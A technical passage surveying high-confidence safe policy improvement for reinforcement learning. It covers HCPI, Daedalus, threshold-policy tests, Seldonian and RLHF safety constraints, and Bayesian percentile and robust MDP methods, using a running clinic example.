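Suppose the clinic considers two new policies that both perform slightly below the level it requires, $\rho^-$. It uses all its data to compute a 95% lower bound for each. Each bound can wrongly exceed $\rho^-$ with probability 5%, and the clinic makes a mistake if either does, so its error rate can be as high as 10%, or $2\delta$. With 100 such policies and independent errors, at least one would pass with probability $1-0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$. This is the multiple comparisons problem. It resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the errors are now in lower bounds. A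 search over continuous policy parameters compares far more than 100 policies, but the bounds for similar policies have similar errors, so the error rate grows more slowly than the number of policies.

### One search and one test

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (HCPI), Thomas and colleagues avoid the problem by testing a single policy on data that played no part in choosing it. The user supplies the trajectories, $\rho^-$ and $\delta$. HCPI then does the following:

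1. It puts one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and four fifths in a test set.
2. It searches for one candidate policy using only the training set.
3. It computes a lower bound on the candidate's performance from the test set.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is at least $\rho^-$, and otherwise answers "No Solution Found".

The search can go through a million policies without affecting the guarantee, because only one of them is tested on the held-out data. The guarantee is exact with the truncated bound and approximate with the t-test or the BCa bootstrap.

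Any batch learning algorithm could supply the candidate, but the policy with the highest estimate may have little chance of passing. HCPI therefore uses the training set to predict the bound that each policy would get on the test set. Write $L(\pi)$ for this prediction and $\hat\rho_{\text{W}}(\pi)$ for the weighted importance sampling estimate of performance. The search maximises

$$f(\pi) = \begin{cases} \hat\rho_{\text{W}}(\pi) & \text{if } L(\pi) \ge \rho^- \\ L(\pi) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

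The algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those it predicts will pass the test on held-out data. If it predicts that none will pass, it picks the one that comes closest to passing.

For example, suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients, 200 for training and 800 for testing, and $\rho^-$ is 0.525. One policy has an estimated performance of 0.60, and its weighted returns have a standard deviation of 1.2. With the t-test, its predicted bound is $0.60 - 1.65 \times 1.2/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.53$, so it should pass. A second policy has a higher estimate, 0.68, but a standard deviation of 3. Its predicted bound is only about 0.505, so the search rejects it. The first policy's predicted bound is only narrowly above $\rho^-$, however. If its weighted returns average 0.59 on the 800 test patients, the bound falls to 0.52 and the clinic gets no new policy.

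### Staying close to the initial policy

The optimizer's curse applies to the search too, so when the training set has only a few trajectories, the policy that looks best on them often does worse on the test set. This overfitting does not weaken the guarantee, but it wastes the only test on a policy that fails.

To curb it, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures of the initial policy $\pi_0$ and some other policy $\pi$:

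$$\mu(a|x) = \alpha\,\pi(a|x) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_0(a|x)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, an action that the initial policy takes 40% of the time must keep a probability between 20% and 70%. A small $\alpha$ limits both overfitting and improvement. HCPI chooses $\alpha$ by cross-validation. It divides the training set into up to 20 parts, optimises a policy on all but one part, scores it on the remaining part, and repeats this for each part. It uses the $\alpha$ with the best average score.

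Mixing also keeps the importance weights small. In the earlier example, doctors prescribed the new drug at 10% of visits and the new policy prescribed it at 90%, so the squared ratio averaged 8.1 per visit. An equal mixture of the two policies prescribes it at 50% of visits, which lowers the average to about 2.8.

Thomas and colleagues tested HCPI on mountain car with $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 trials per setting. With the exact bound, HCPI never changed the policy when given 50 trajectories. It found improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when it used cross-validation. The t-test needed fewer trajectories than the exact bound, and BCa needed fewer than the t-test. All three versions switched to an optimal policy when given 5,000 trajectories.

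### When the baseline's performance is itself an estimate

In these experiments, $\rho^-$ was an estimate of the initial policy's performance from data. Such an estimate is too low about half the time, and the guarantee then allows a policy worse than the baseline. If returns at the clinic have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average over 1,000 patients has a standard error of about 0.013, so an undetected loss of 0.01 would not be unusual. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) also objects that HCPI does not account for uncertainty in the baseline's value.

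The clinic could fix this by setting $\rho^-$ to an upper confidence bound on the baseline's performance. If that bound and the safety test each fail with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline is at most 5%. But this raises the requirement from 0.525 to about 0.55, and the policy in the example would no longer have a realistic chance of passing. Cho and colleagues instead estimate the difference between the two policies directly, which usually makes better use of the data.

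### Repeating the search

Thomas and colleagues propose Daedalus, an algorithm for organisations that can keep collecting data and may want more than one improvement. Daedalus keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only the initial policy. In each round, it collects a batch of trajectories using the listed policy with the best estimated performance. It adds a fifth of the batch to the training set and the rest to the test set, then searches for a candidate policy and tests it. If the candidate passes and has better estimated performance than every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it to the list and empties the test set.

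The probability of accepting a bad policy is at most $\delta$ in each round, but the probability of accepting at least one can grow with the number of rounds. The 2015 paper bounded this probability over $k$ rounds by $\min\{1, 2\delta\}$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to $\min\{1, k\delta\}$, which had already appeared in his dissertation. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound for ten rounds is therefore 50% instead of 10%, and from 20 rounds on it is 100%, so there is no guarantee.

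The true probability may be lower. If the rounds were independent, it would be at most $1-(1-\delta)^k$, or about 40% for ten rounds at $\delta = 0.05$. Thomas points out that nobody has shown this to hold for Daedalus, whose rounds all use the same training set. A clinic that plans ten rounds and accepts a total risk of 5% can set $\delta$ to 0.005 in each round, which makes every test harder to pass.

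For practical use, Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that never empties the test set. Later tests then have more data, but they are no longer independent of the search. Suppose the first candidate passes because of some lucky test trajectories. Daedalus2 uses this policy to collect the next batch, that batch influences the second candidate, and the second candidate's test includes the lucky trajectories again. The weighted returns of those trajectories are no longer unbiased estimates of the second candidate's performance, so the proof fails. The guarantee holds until the first change of policy, because the initial policy has generated all the data up to that point. After that, Thomas and colleagues rely on a judgement that the bias is small compared with the slack in the exact bound.

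Their results with Daedalus2 fit this judgement. The bootstrap version improved the policy with as few as 50 trajectories. Because no batch in the experiments was smaller than that, this must have happened in the first round, before any reuse of test data, with ten trajectories for the search and 40 for the test. On mountain car, fewer than 0.6% of the policies that any version declared safe were worse than $\rho^-$, and on a small gridworld there were no errors. Daedalus2 also learned faster than a single run of HCPI, because data from better policies give tighter bounds on even better policies. After 200 trajectories on mountain car, the approximate versions reached a normalised return of 0.7 to 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single run.

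The low error rate is weaker evidence for the test than it looks, because a false acceptance can only occur when the candidate is worse than $\rho^-$. In these problems, the initial policy left so much room for improvement that the search may rarely have proposed such a candidate. Starting from a policy that no candidate can beat would be a harder trial of the test.

### Testing many thresholds at once

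Cho and colleagues include such a trial. They study threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score reaches a cutoff, such as patients above a certain risk level or users whom an advertisement is likely to influence. Each person receives one decision, so there are no long products of importance weights. Their methods also use 20% of the data to choose a policy and 80% to test it, but they test its difference from the baseline. For example, the clinic might now treat patients with a risk score of at least 60 and consider lowering the cutoff to 50. The two policies differ only for patients who score at least 50 but below 60, so all other patients contribute zero to the estimated difference. A doubly robust estimator reduces the noise from the patients between the cutoffs.

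CSPI, the simpler method, selects one cutoff. HCPI only predicts whether a policy will pass, whereas CSPI estimates the probability of passing, multiplies it by the estimated gain and picks the cutoff with the highest product. The choice is still unstable because it is based on a fifth of the data, and if it turns out badly, no second cutoff can be tested.

CSPI-MT can test several cutoffs. It starts with the one most likely to pass, then considers others with larger estimated gains, adding each only if it predicts that all the cutoffs chosen so far will still pass. It then tests the whole set with simultaneous confidence bands, which are lower bounds that all hold together with probability $1-\delta$. If they all hold, every cutoff that passes is better than the baseline, so the method can use the full dataset to pick the most promising of these without weakening the guarantee.

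The bands must be wider than a bound for a single test, by an amount that depends on how strongly the candidates' errors correlate. A single 95% lower bound lies 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. For ten candidates with independent errors, the distance would be about 2.57 standard errors, while for ten nearly identical cutoffs it stays close to 1.645. CSPI-MT estimates the correlation, simulates 10,000 sets of errors with it, and uses them to calculate the required distance.

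In the trial with an unbeatable baseline, the treatment harmed everyone slightly and the baseline treated no one, so any change was a mistake. Choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain, without a safety test, led to a mistake more than 80% of the time. CSPI, CSPI-MT and both versions of HCPI kept their error rates below the chosen level at every level from 1% to 20%. This result is useful evidence because the methods of Cho and colleagues have only an asymptotic guarantee, which holds in the limit of large samples. The paper gives the trial's sample size as both 2,000 and 12,000.

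The evaluation used 500 simulations at each error level $\delta$, on two synthetic problems and on resampled data from a French experiment with 33,797 job seekers. In the French data, the policies used age to decide who received public instead of private counselling. At $\delta = 0.05$, both new methods found an improvement more than twice as often as HCPI with a t-test on the synthetic problems, and 50% more often on the French data. At the strictest level, $\delta = 0.01$, their average gain was at least four times as large as HCPI's. Part of the advantage on the synthetic problems arose because the regression model inside the estimator had the correct form there.

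The version of HCPI with a finite-sample guarantee returned no new policy on any of these problems. But Cho and colleagues replaced its truncated bound with one based on Hoeffding's inequality, so the result is weak evidence of how the bound that Thomas and colleagues designed would perform.

Testing several cutoffs helped most on a synthetic problem where treatment harmed people with scores in the lowest eighth, helped those in the highest eighth and had no effect on the rest. The baseline treated everyone. Any cutoff in the middle range achieves the same gain by excluding the people whom treatment harms, but higher cutoffs also exclude more people whom it doesn't affect, and their outcomes add noise. A method that chooses a cutoff by its estimated gain can therefore easily pick one whose improvement is hard to prove, whereas CSPI-MT starts with the cutoff whose improvement is easiest to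 prove.

When the candidates form a short list fixed in advance, simultaneous bounds can make a separate test set unnecessary. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes $N$ responses and a scoring program selects one. A larger $N$ always raises the selected response's score, but accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose and then fell, because selection increasingly favored responses that the program had scored too highly. The baseline is $N=1$, the model without selection. The method computes simultaneous lower bounds on the improvement for every $N$ on the list, picks the $N$ with the highest bound, and stays with $N=1$ if no bound is positive.

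Importance weights for whole responses normally require the model's probabilities, which companies often keep private, but here the weights depend only on each response's rank. If a response scores higher than a share $F$ of the model's responses to the same prompt, its weight is about $NF^{N-1}$. For $N=4$, a median response has a weight of 0.5 and the best possible response has a weight of 4. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate $F$ by drawing more responses. Their guarantee against harm is asymptotic too.

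The simpler Bonferroni correction tests each of $K$ candidates at level $\delta/K$. It ignores correlations between errors, so it is stricter than necessary, but it needs no simulation. *StepCOPS* (2026) splits $\delta$ this way to select among language-model policies, with an exact bound on a low quantile of a policy's score instead of its average. It requires the user to fix everything else before looking at the test data, including the candidates, weight clipping, preprocessing and tie-breaking rule, since any of these choices could let test data influence the search.

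### Using the baseline where the learner abstains

HCPI accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole, so it can reject a policy that clearly helps one group of patients because of bad decisions for another. *Policy Learning with Abstention* builds candidates that depart from the baseline only for some patients. For each patient, the learner may choose treatment, no treatment or abstention. The reward for abstaining is the average of the two possible outcomes plus a small bonus $p$. The better option exceeds that average by half the size of the treatment effect, so a learner that knew the effects would abstain only where the effect is smaller than $2p$ in either direction.

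In practice, the learner doesn't know the effects, so it looks for disagreement among good policies. It finds the best policy on half of the training data and collects all policies that do almost as well. For each of these, it makes a version that abstains wherever the policy disagrees with the best one. It then picks the version with the highest estimated reward on the other half, including bonuses for abstaining. Finally, it replaces every abstention with the baseline's decision. The candidate and baseline are then identical for those patients, which removes their noise from the estimated difference and makes the test easier to pass. A higher bonus leads to more abstention, which reduces the possible gain.

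The experiments used five bonuses from 0 to 0.2. The method tests the resulting candidates on held-out data, starting with the lowest bonus, and returns the first whose lower bound on the improvement is positive. A Bonferroni correction puts each bound 2.33 standard errors below the estimate instead of 1.645.

The simulated patients had five characteristics, two of which determined the treatment effect. The comparison included both versions of HCPI and a plain learner that tested the policy with the highest estimated value. With 500 patients or fewer, the plain learner did best, perhaps because the abstaining learner splits its training data one more time. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining method had the highest improvement rate and the largest average gain, and its mistake rate stayed at or below 5%. The paper plots the improvement rates without giving the numbers. It assumes only two treatments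 and, in these experiments, known probabilities of treatment.

### Constraints other than performance

A split into search and test can protect more than expected return. Thomas and three co-authors generalised it in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) as the Seldonian framework. The user defines a function $g$ that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and the algorithm must satisfy

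$$\Pr\big(g(\text{alg}(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\text{alg}(D)$ is whatever the algorithm returns from data $D$. HCPI is the special case $g(\pi) = \rho^- - \rho(\pi)$. Other choices of $g$ can limit the harm to patients or the difference in treatment between two groups, and the framework also covers learning problems without sequences of decisions. "No Solution Found" counts as acceptable by definition. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies a limit of the approach: a Seldonian algorithm can certify a solution that it returns, but it cannot regulate one that a third party has already trained.

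*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. The method trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on separate judgements of harmfulness. The search maximises reward while keeping the average cost plus a safety margin below a threshold $\tau$. The margin is larger than the later test requires, to compensate for overfitting. The trained language model then answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound exceeds $\tau$, the algorithm returns no solution.

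This test needs no importance weights, because the candidate can answer the held-out prompts itself. A clinic could not run such a test without treating patients under the new policy. However, the test uses the cost model's scores in place of real outcomes. The theorem bounds the average of these scores, so if the model does not score some kind of harmful answer as harmful, the test will not detect it.

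In 30 trials with a small language model and $\delta = 0.1$, Chittepu and colleagues observed no failures. This is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so it only just supports the promised limit of 10%. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials never showed the test rejecting an unsafe model. In a separate comparison at five cost thresholds, with one run each, their method met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test, missed the two strictest. Both evaluations measured safety with the learned cost model.

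As an outside check, Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their model's answers to 100 new prompts with those of Safe RLHF. GPT-4 rated their model's answer less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. The guarantee also depends on prompts after deployment resembling those in the data. The researchers acknowledge that it can weaken when users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

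## Optimising a percentile of the Bayesian posterior

HCPI, the search-and-test method, reserves four fifths of the clinic's records for a single test, which leaves one fifth for the search. Percentile methods can use all the records to choose a policy, because they hold the data fixed and treat the environment as uncertain. If a policy's performance is at least 8 with 95% posterior probability, that remains true however the clinic found the policy, since using the data to choose a policy does not change the posterior. However, the guarantee depends on a prior.

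### From counts to a posterior

Suppose a severe patient can be in one of three states a month later: mild, severe or in hospital. For each drug, the model then has three unknown probabilities $p = (p_1, p_2, p_3)$ that sum to 1. The usual prior for such a list is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is

$$f(p) \propto p_1^{\alpha_1-1}\, p_2^{\alpha_2-1}\, p_3^{\alpha_3-1}$$

To update the Dirichlet prior, one adds the observed counts to its parameters $\alpha_i$. The posterior mean of $p_i$ is the updated $\alpha_i$ divided by the sum of all the updated parameters, and the variance is roughly inversely proportional to that sum. The prior $\alpha = (1,1,1)$ gives every possible list of probabilities the same density and has the same effect on the posterior mean as one extra patient in each state.

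The clinic's records contain 97 severe patients on the standard drug, of whom 39 were mild a month later, 49 severe and 9 in hospital. The posterior is Dirichlet(40, 50, 10), with mean probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Seven patients took the new drug, of whom 5 were mild a month later, 1 severe and 1 in hospital. Their posterior is Dirichlet(6, 2, 2), with means of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that the rewards from next month onwards are worth 12 if the patient is mild next month, 8 if severe and 2 if in hospital, whichever drug the clinic prescribes now. On average over the posterior, the standard drug is worth 9.0 and the new drug 9.2. The five rows below are illustrative draws from the posterior, and each is a complete model with probabilities for both drugs.

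| Draw | Standard drug: mild, severe, hospital | Value | New drug: mild, severe, hospital | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42, 0.49, 0.09 | 9.14 | 0.71, 0.17, 0.12 | 10.12 |
| 2 | 0.36, 0.52, 0.12 | 8.72 | 0.48, 0.20, 0.32 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.47, 0.08 | 9.32 | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 10.72 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.48, 0.12 | 8.88 | 0.43, 0.24, 0.33 | 7.74 |
| 5 | 0.38, 0.54, 0.08 | 9.04 | 0.62, 0.26, 0.12 | 9.76 |

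In these draws, the new drug again has the higher average, 9.27 against 9.02. But if the clinic compares the drugs by the value each reaches in at least four models out of five, which is the second-lowest number in each column, the standard drug ranks higher, with 8.88 against 8.00. With many more draws, these values would settle at about 8.75 for the standard drug and 8.2 for the new one.

The percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor (2010) study in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, applies this rule to whole policies:

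$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{P}\big(\rho(\pi, M) \ge y \,\big|\, D\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The solution is a policy and a number $y$ such that the policy's true performance is at least $y$ with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. In finance, $y$ is called the value-at-risk. Setting $\delta = 0.5$ maximises the median over models, and $\delta = 0$ maximises the worst case. If $y$ is too low, a clinic can collect more data before it changes anything. However, $y$ is a lower bound on the new policy's own performance and does not measure its improvement over the baseline.

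The criterion protects against a wrong model but not against bad luck with individual patients, because $\rho$ is already an average over their possible outcomes in each model. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that this suits problems in which one policy covers many cases, since chance variation between cases largely averages out, while an error in the model affects all of them.

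### Why the criterion is hard to optimise

Searching over policies is the difficult part. Evaluating one policy is easy because a computer only has to solve a system of linear equations, one per state, for each posterior draw, then sort the resulting performance values.

In an ordinary MDP, dynamic programming finds the best action in each state from the values of the states that may follow. The percentile criterion can't generally be optimised one state at a time like this. Suppose models A, B and C are equally probable and $\delta = 1/3$, so the guarantee may fail in one of them. A new drug for mild patients is an improvement except in model A, where it does serious harm. A new drug for severe patients is an improvement except in model B, where it does serious harm. Either switch alone raises the guaranteed performance, because it does harm in only one model. Making both switches lowers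 it, because they do harm in two. If the second drug also did harm only in model A, making both switches would raise it. The right drug for severe patients therefore depends on what mild patients receive, even if the values of the next states are known.

The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz point out that even without the percentile, finding a single policy with the highest average performance over several models is NP-hard.

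The problem is easier when the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain, with a normal distribution. A policy's performance is then a weighted sum of normal variables and is itself normal. Its percentile is the mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, which standard convex optimisation can maximise. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz instead use an integer program that handles any posterior consisting of finitely many models. A binary variable for each model indicates whether the guarantee may fail there, and a constraint limits the total probability of the models where it may. The formulation does not require errors in different states to be independent. They apply it to stocks of relief supplies in a slow disaster such as a famine, where the percentile is the smallest budget that covers the expected costs with a chosen probability.

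For uncertain transitions with Dirichlet posteriors, Delage and Mannor use a second-order approximation. Let $\bar P$ be the matrix of posterior mean transition probabilities under a policy, $\Delta$ the unknown deviation from it, $r$ the rewards, $d$ the probabilities of the first state, and $X = (I-\gamma\bar P)^{-1}$. The policy's performance is then

$$\rho = d^{\mathsf T}\big(Xr + \gamma X\Delta Xr + \gamma^2 X\Delta X\Delta Xr + \dots\big)$$

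The first term is the performance in the mean model. The second averages to zero because $\Delta$ does. The average of the third follows from the variances and covariances of the Dirichlet distribution, which have simple formulas. The approximation drops all later terms, and the method then searches for the policy with the highest remaining sum.

This sum approximates the posterior mean of performance rather than its percentile, but the two are close when data are plentiful. By Cantelli's inequality, the $\delta$-percentile of any quantity lies at most $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ standard deviations below its mean. If every relevant state-action pair has at least $n$ observations, the standard deviation shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so optimising the sum instead of the percentile lowers the percentile by at most order $1/\sqrt{\delta n}$. Four times as many records halve this bound, but with seven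 patients it offers little protection. In the example, the next states have fixed values, so the correction term is zero and the method would choose the new drug because of its higher mean.

### The worst case over a set of models

Another approach replaces the percentile with a worst case. It takes an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ that contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$ and computes

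$$\hat\rho = \max_\pi \min_{M \in \mathcal P} \rho(\pi, M)$$

If the true model is in the set, the policy performs at least as well in it as in the worst model of the set. So $\hat\rho$ is a lower bound on the policy's true performance with probability at least $1-\delta$, as *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) proves. This bound also can't exceed the best $y$ in the percentile criterion.

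For arbitrary sets this problem is NP-hard too. It becomes tractable if the set is rectangular, meaning that it consists of a separate set $\mathcal P_{x,a}$ for each state-action pair and allows every combination of their members. The worst probabilities for one pair then do not depend on those for any other, and dynamic programming works again:

$$v(x) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal P_{x,a}} \big(R(x,a) + \gamma\, p^{\mathsf T} v\big)$$

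The algorithm starts from any guess for $v$ and repeatedly applies this update to all states. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge.

The usual choice for $\mathcal P_{x,a}$ is a ball of radius $\psi$ around the posterior mean $\bar p$, which contains every $p$ whose absolute differences from $\bar p$ add up to at most $\psi$. The worst case is easy to find because it moves a probability of $\psi/2$ from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. If the radius for the new drug is 0.4, the worst case moves 0.2 from mild to hospital and lowers the drug's value from 9.2 to 7.2. A radius of 0.14 for the standard drug lowers its value only from 9.0 to 8.3, so the clinic keeps the standard drug.

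A ball that contains the true probabilities with a given posterior probability is a credible region. To estimate its radius, one draws many models from the posterior and takes a high percentile of their distances from the mean. Each pair of state and action has its own ball, and all the balls must contain the true probabilities at once, so with $S$ states and $A$ actions each may fail with probability only $\delta/(SA)$. For 50 states, five actions and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 0.0002, so even 5,000 draws contain on average only one outside the ball. Behzadian and colleagues call the construction impractical for large numbers of states and actions.

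Rectangular sets are also pessimistic because they include models in which every drug does badly in every state at the same time. If the data suggest that the new drug is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, a rectangular set can't represent this and still includes models in which the drug fails exactly where the policy uses it.

### What a credible region covers needlessly

A set that contains the true model with probability $1-\delta$ is sufficient for a valid lower bound, but not necessary. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) reuses an example from Behzadian and colleagues that shows how much the difference can matter. In the example, a single action leads to one of three outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior over their probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), and $\delta = 0.2$.

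The expected return is $0.25 - 1.25\,p_3$, where $p_3$ is the probability of the bad outcome. The 80th percentile of $p_3$ is $1 - 0.2^{1/20} \approx 0.077$, so the percentile criterion guarantees a return of 0.153 (Lobo and colleagues give 0.17). Their 80% credible region, built from 100 posterior draws, has a radius of 0.277. In the worst case within this region, about 0.14 of probability moves to the bad outcome, and the guaranteed return falls to about 0.02.

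Most of that radius comes from uncertainty about how probability divides between the first two outcomes, which have the same value. The region has to cover this uncertainty because it bounds errors in every direction, but the worst-case calculation then applies the whole radius in the one direction that lowers the return.

A much smaller set gives the correct bound here. It contains a single distribution, in which $p_3$ is 0.077 and the other two outcomes are equally likely. Its return is 0.153, and the true return is at least that high with probability 80%, so the bound is valid even though the probability that this is exactly the true distribution is zero.

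Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, state the general condition. A credible region ensures that, with high probability, the worst case is low enough for all possible values of the next states. It is enough if it is low enough for the one value function $\hat v$ that the robust calculation returns:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\min_{p \in \mathcal P_{x,a}} p^{\mathsf T}\hat v \,\le\, (p^*_{x,a})^{\mathsf T}\hat v \;\Big|\; D\Big) \ge 1 - \frac{\delta}{SA}$$

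where $p^*_{x,a}$ are the true transition probabilities. If this inequality holds for every pair at once, each update in the calculation is no higher than the true one, and a value function built from such updates can't exceed the policy's true value. The argument treats $\hat v$ as a constant, which it is once the data are fixed. Under a frequentist guarantee the data vary, $\hat v$ varies with them, and the shortcut fails.

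### Fitting the sets to the value function

The condition is circular, because the sets determine $\hat v$ and $\hat v$ determines which sets are large enough. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), approaches the solution in rounds:

1. It starts a list with one plausible value function, such as that of the best policy in the posterior mean model.
2. For each value function $v$ on the list and each state-action pair, it finds the $\delta/(SA)$ percentile of $p^{\mathsf T}v$ over the posterior draws.
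3. For each pair, it computes the smallest ball that contains, for every $v$ on the list, at least one $p$ with $p^{\mathsf T}v$ no higher than that percentile. This is a linear program, which also chooses the ball's centre.
4. It solves the robust MDP with these balls and gets a new value function.
5. If the balls are also large enough for the new value function, it stops. Otherwise it adds the function to the list and returns to step 2.

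The theorem shows that when RSVF stops, its bound on the returned policy's performance holds with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$, but it doesn't show that the bound is tight. RSVF may never stop, so the implementation in the conference version of *Beyond Confidence Regions* switches to credible regions after 100 rounds.

For a single known value function $v$, the best set contains every $p$ for which $p^{\mathsf T}v$ is at or above the percentile. Percentiles are not convex in general, and the intersection of these sets over all possible value functions may be too small to give a valid bound, although computing it in advance would be simpler.

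Petrik and Russell first tested a single update. An action led to five states with known values from 1 to 5, the prior was uniform, and they simulated 200 datasets for each sample size. With credible regions, the 95% lower bound was never above the true value. RSVF's bound was tighter and was too high about 5% of the time, which matches the accepted failure rate. Using the posterior mean gave the smallest error but no meaningful protection.

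Results in complete MDPs were more mixed. On RiverSwim, a standard problem in which an agent swims up a river against the current, RSVF's bounds were clearly tighter than those from credible regions, which barely improved on distribution-free sets because the prior contained little information. In a model of a growing pest population, where the prior was informative, credible regions did better and RSVF better still. An earlier paper on RSVF, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018), reports an improvement over credible regions of almost a factor of two in a similar model. However, none of the robust methods, including RSVF, ever gave too high a bound in these MDPs, so the bounds were still looser than a 5% or 10% failure rate requires. The 2018 paper attributes this to dividing $\delta$ among all pairs, to the approximate construction of the sets and to rectangularity.

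### Weighting the outcomes that matter

Behzadian and colleagues keep credible regions but change their shape. They prove that the gap between the best possible percentile $y^*$ and the robust guarantee satisfies

$$y^* - \hat\rho \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{x,a}\,\beta_{x,a}$$

where the span $\beta_{x,a}$ is the largest difference in value between any two members of $\mathcal P_{x,a}$. A set can be large and still have a small span if it extends mainly in directions that hardly affect the value.

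To control the shape, they multiply the deviation for each next state by a weight $w_i$ when they measure distance. A high weight allows only a small error in that state's probability. Their algorithm first solves the posterior mean model to get a value $z_i$ for each next state, including the immediate reward. For balls based on the sum of absolute deviations, it then sets

$$w_i \propto |z_i - \lambda|^{1/3}$$

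where $\lambda$ is the median of the values. States with unusually good or bad values therefore get the most weight. Reshaping a set may push the true model out of it, so the algorithm finally recomputes each radius from posterior draws until the set again has the required probability.

In the example with three outcomes, the median value is 0.25. The first two outcomes get a weight of zero, so the set restricts only the probability of the bad one. That probability has a mean of 0.048, and a band of 0.045 on either side contains it with 80% probability. Its worst-case value is 0.092, which gives a guaranteed return of 0.135. This is far above the 0.02 from the unweighted region and not much below the 0.153 obtained from the percentile itself. The gap remains because the band also excludes unusually low probabilities of the bad outcome, which is unnecessary for a lower bound on the return.

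The reshaped sets are still credible regions, so the guarantee does not depend on whether a loop terminates. If the value function from the mean model differs from the final one, their shape is not ideal, but the bound is still valid.

The experiments covered five problems with $\delta = 0.05$. Behzadian and colleagues measured the guarantee's shortfall from the best return in the posterior mean model, as a fraction of that return. Replacing equal weights with optimised ones reduced the shortfall from 0.60 to 0.25 on RiverSwim, from 1.56 to 0.41 on a machine replacement problem, from 5.24 to 1.84 on a pest population model and from 0.77 to 0.12 on balancing a pole on a cart. On inventory management it fell only from 0.97 to 0.90, which leaves a guarantee of a tenth of the best return in the mean model. The geometric mean reduction across the five problems was a factor of 2.8. A shortfall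 of zero may be unattainable, since the best return in the mean model can exceed the best percentile.

They also derived frequentist versions of the weighted sets, for which the average factor was 1.6. The theorem for these versions requires weights that don't depend on the data used to set the radius, but the experiments used the same data to choose the weights and set the radius.

### Taking the percentile at every step

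Lobo and colleagues do without explicit sets. In the robust update, they replace the worst case over a set with a percentile of the posterior:

$$v(x) = \max_a \operatorname{VaR}_\alpha\big[R(x,a) + \gamma\,\tilde p_{x,a}^{\,\mathsf T} v\big]$$

Here $\tilde p_{x,a}$ is a random draw from the posterior, and $\operatorname{VaR}_\alpha$ is the value that the bracket reaches or exceeds with probability $1-\alpha$. The algorithm uses a fixed set of posterior draws. For each state and action, it computes the bracket under every draw and finds the $\alpha$ percentile. In each state, it then keeps the action with the highest percentile. It repeats these steps until the values hardly change. The update has the same convergence property as the robust update. If the posterior is normal, a formula using its mean and covariance gives the percentile without sorting the draws.

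With $\alpha = \delta/S$, the calculated values are below the policy's true values in all states at once with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. The divisor is $S$ instead of $SA$ because the bound only has to hold for the action the policy takes in each state. In the earlier example with 50 states and five actions, this raises each percentile from 0.02% to 0.1%, which for a normal posterior is 3.1 standard deviations below the mean instead of 3.5. Applying the percentile criterion directly to a normally distributed return would need only 1.6 standard deviations.

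The result is therefore a lower bound on the percentile criterion, not its exact optimum. Lobo and colleagues prove that the gap closes as data accumulate. For large samples of size $N$, it is at most about

$$\frac{2\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta/S)\,\sigma_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt N}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives percentiles of the standard normal distribution and $\sigma_{\max}$ measures the largest uncertainty in any one-step value. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ alone is 20, so the bound can remain large with moderate amounts of data.

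The method is equivalent to a robust MDP whose sets depend on the value function, which permits a comparison of sizes. In large samples, a credible region at the same level $\alpha$ extends further than the implied set in at least one direction, by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}$$

where the numerator contains a percentile of the chi-squared distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the factor is about 1.9 with five states and 5.0 with 50. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of states, because a credible region has to cover errors in $S-1$ directions at once and a percentile covers only one.

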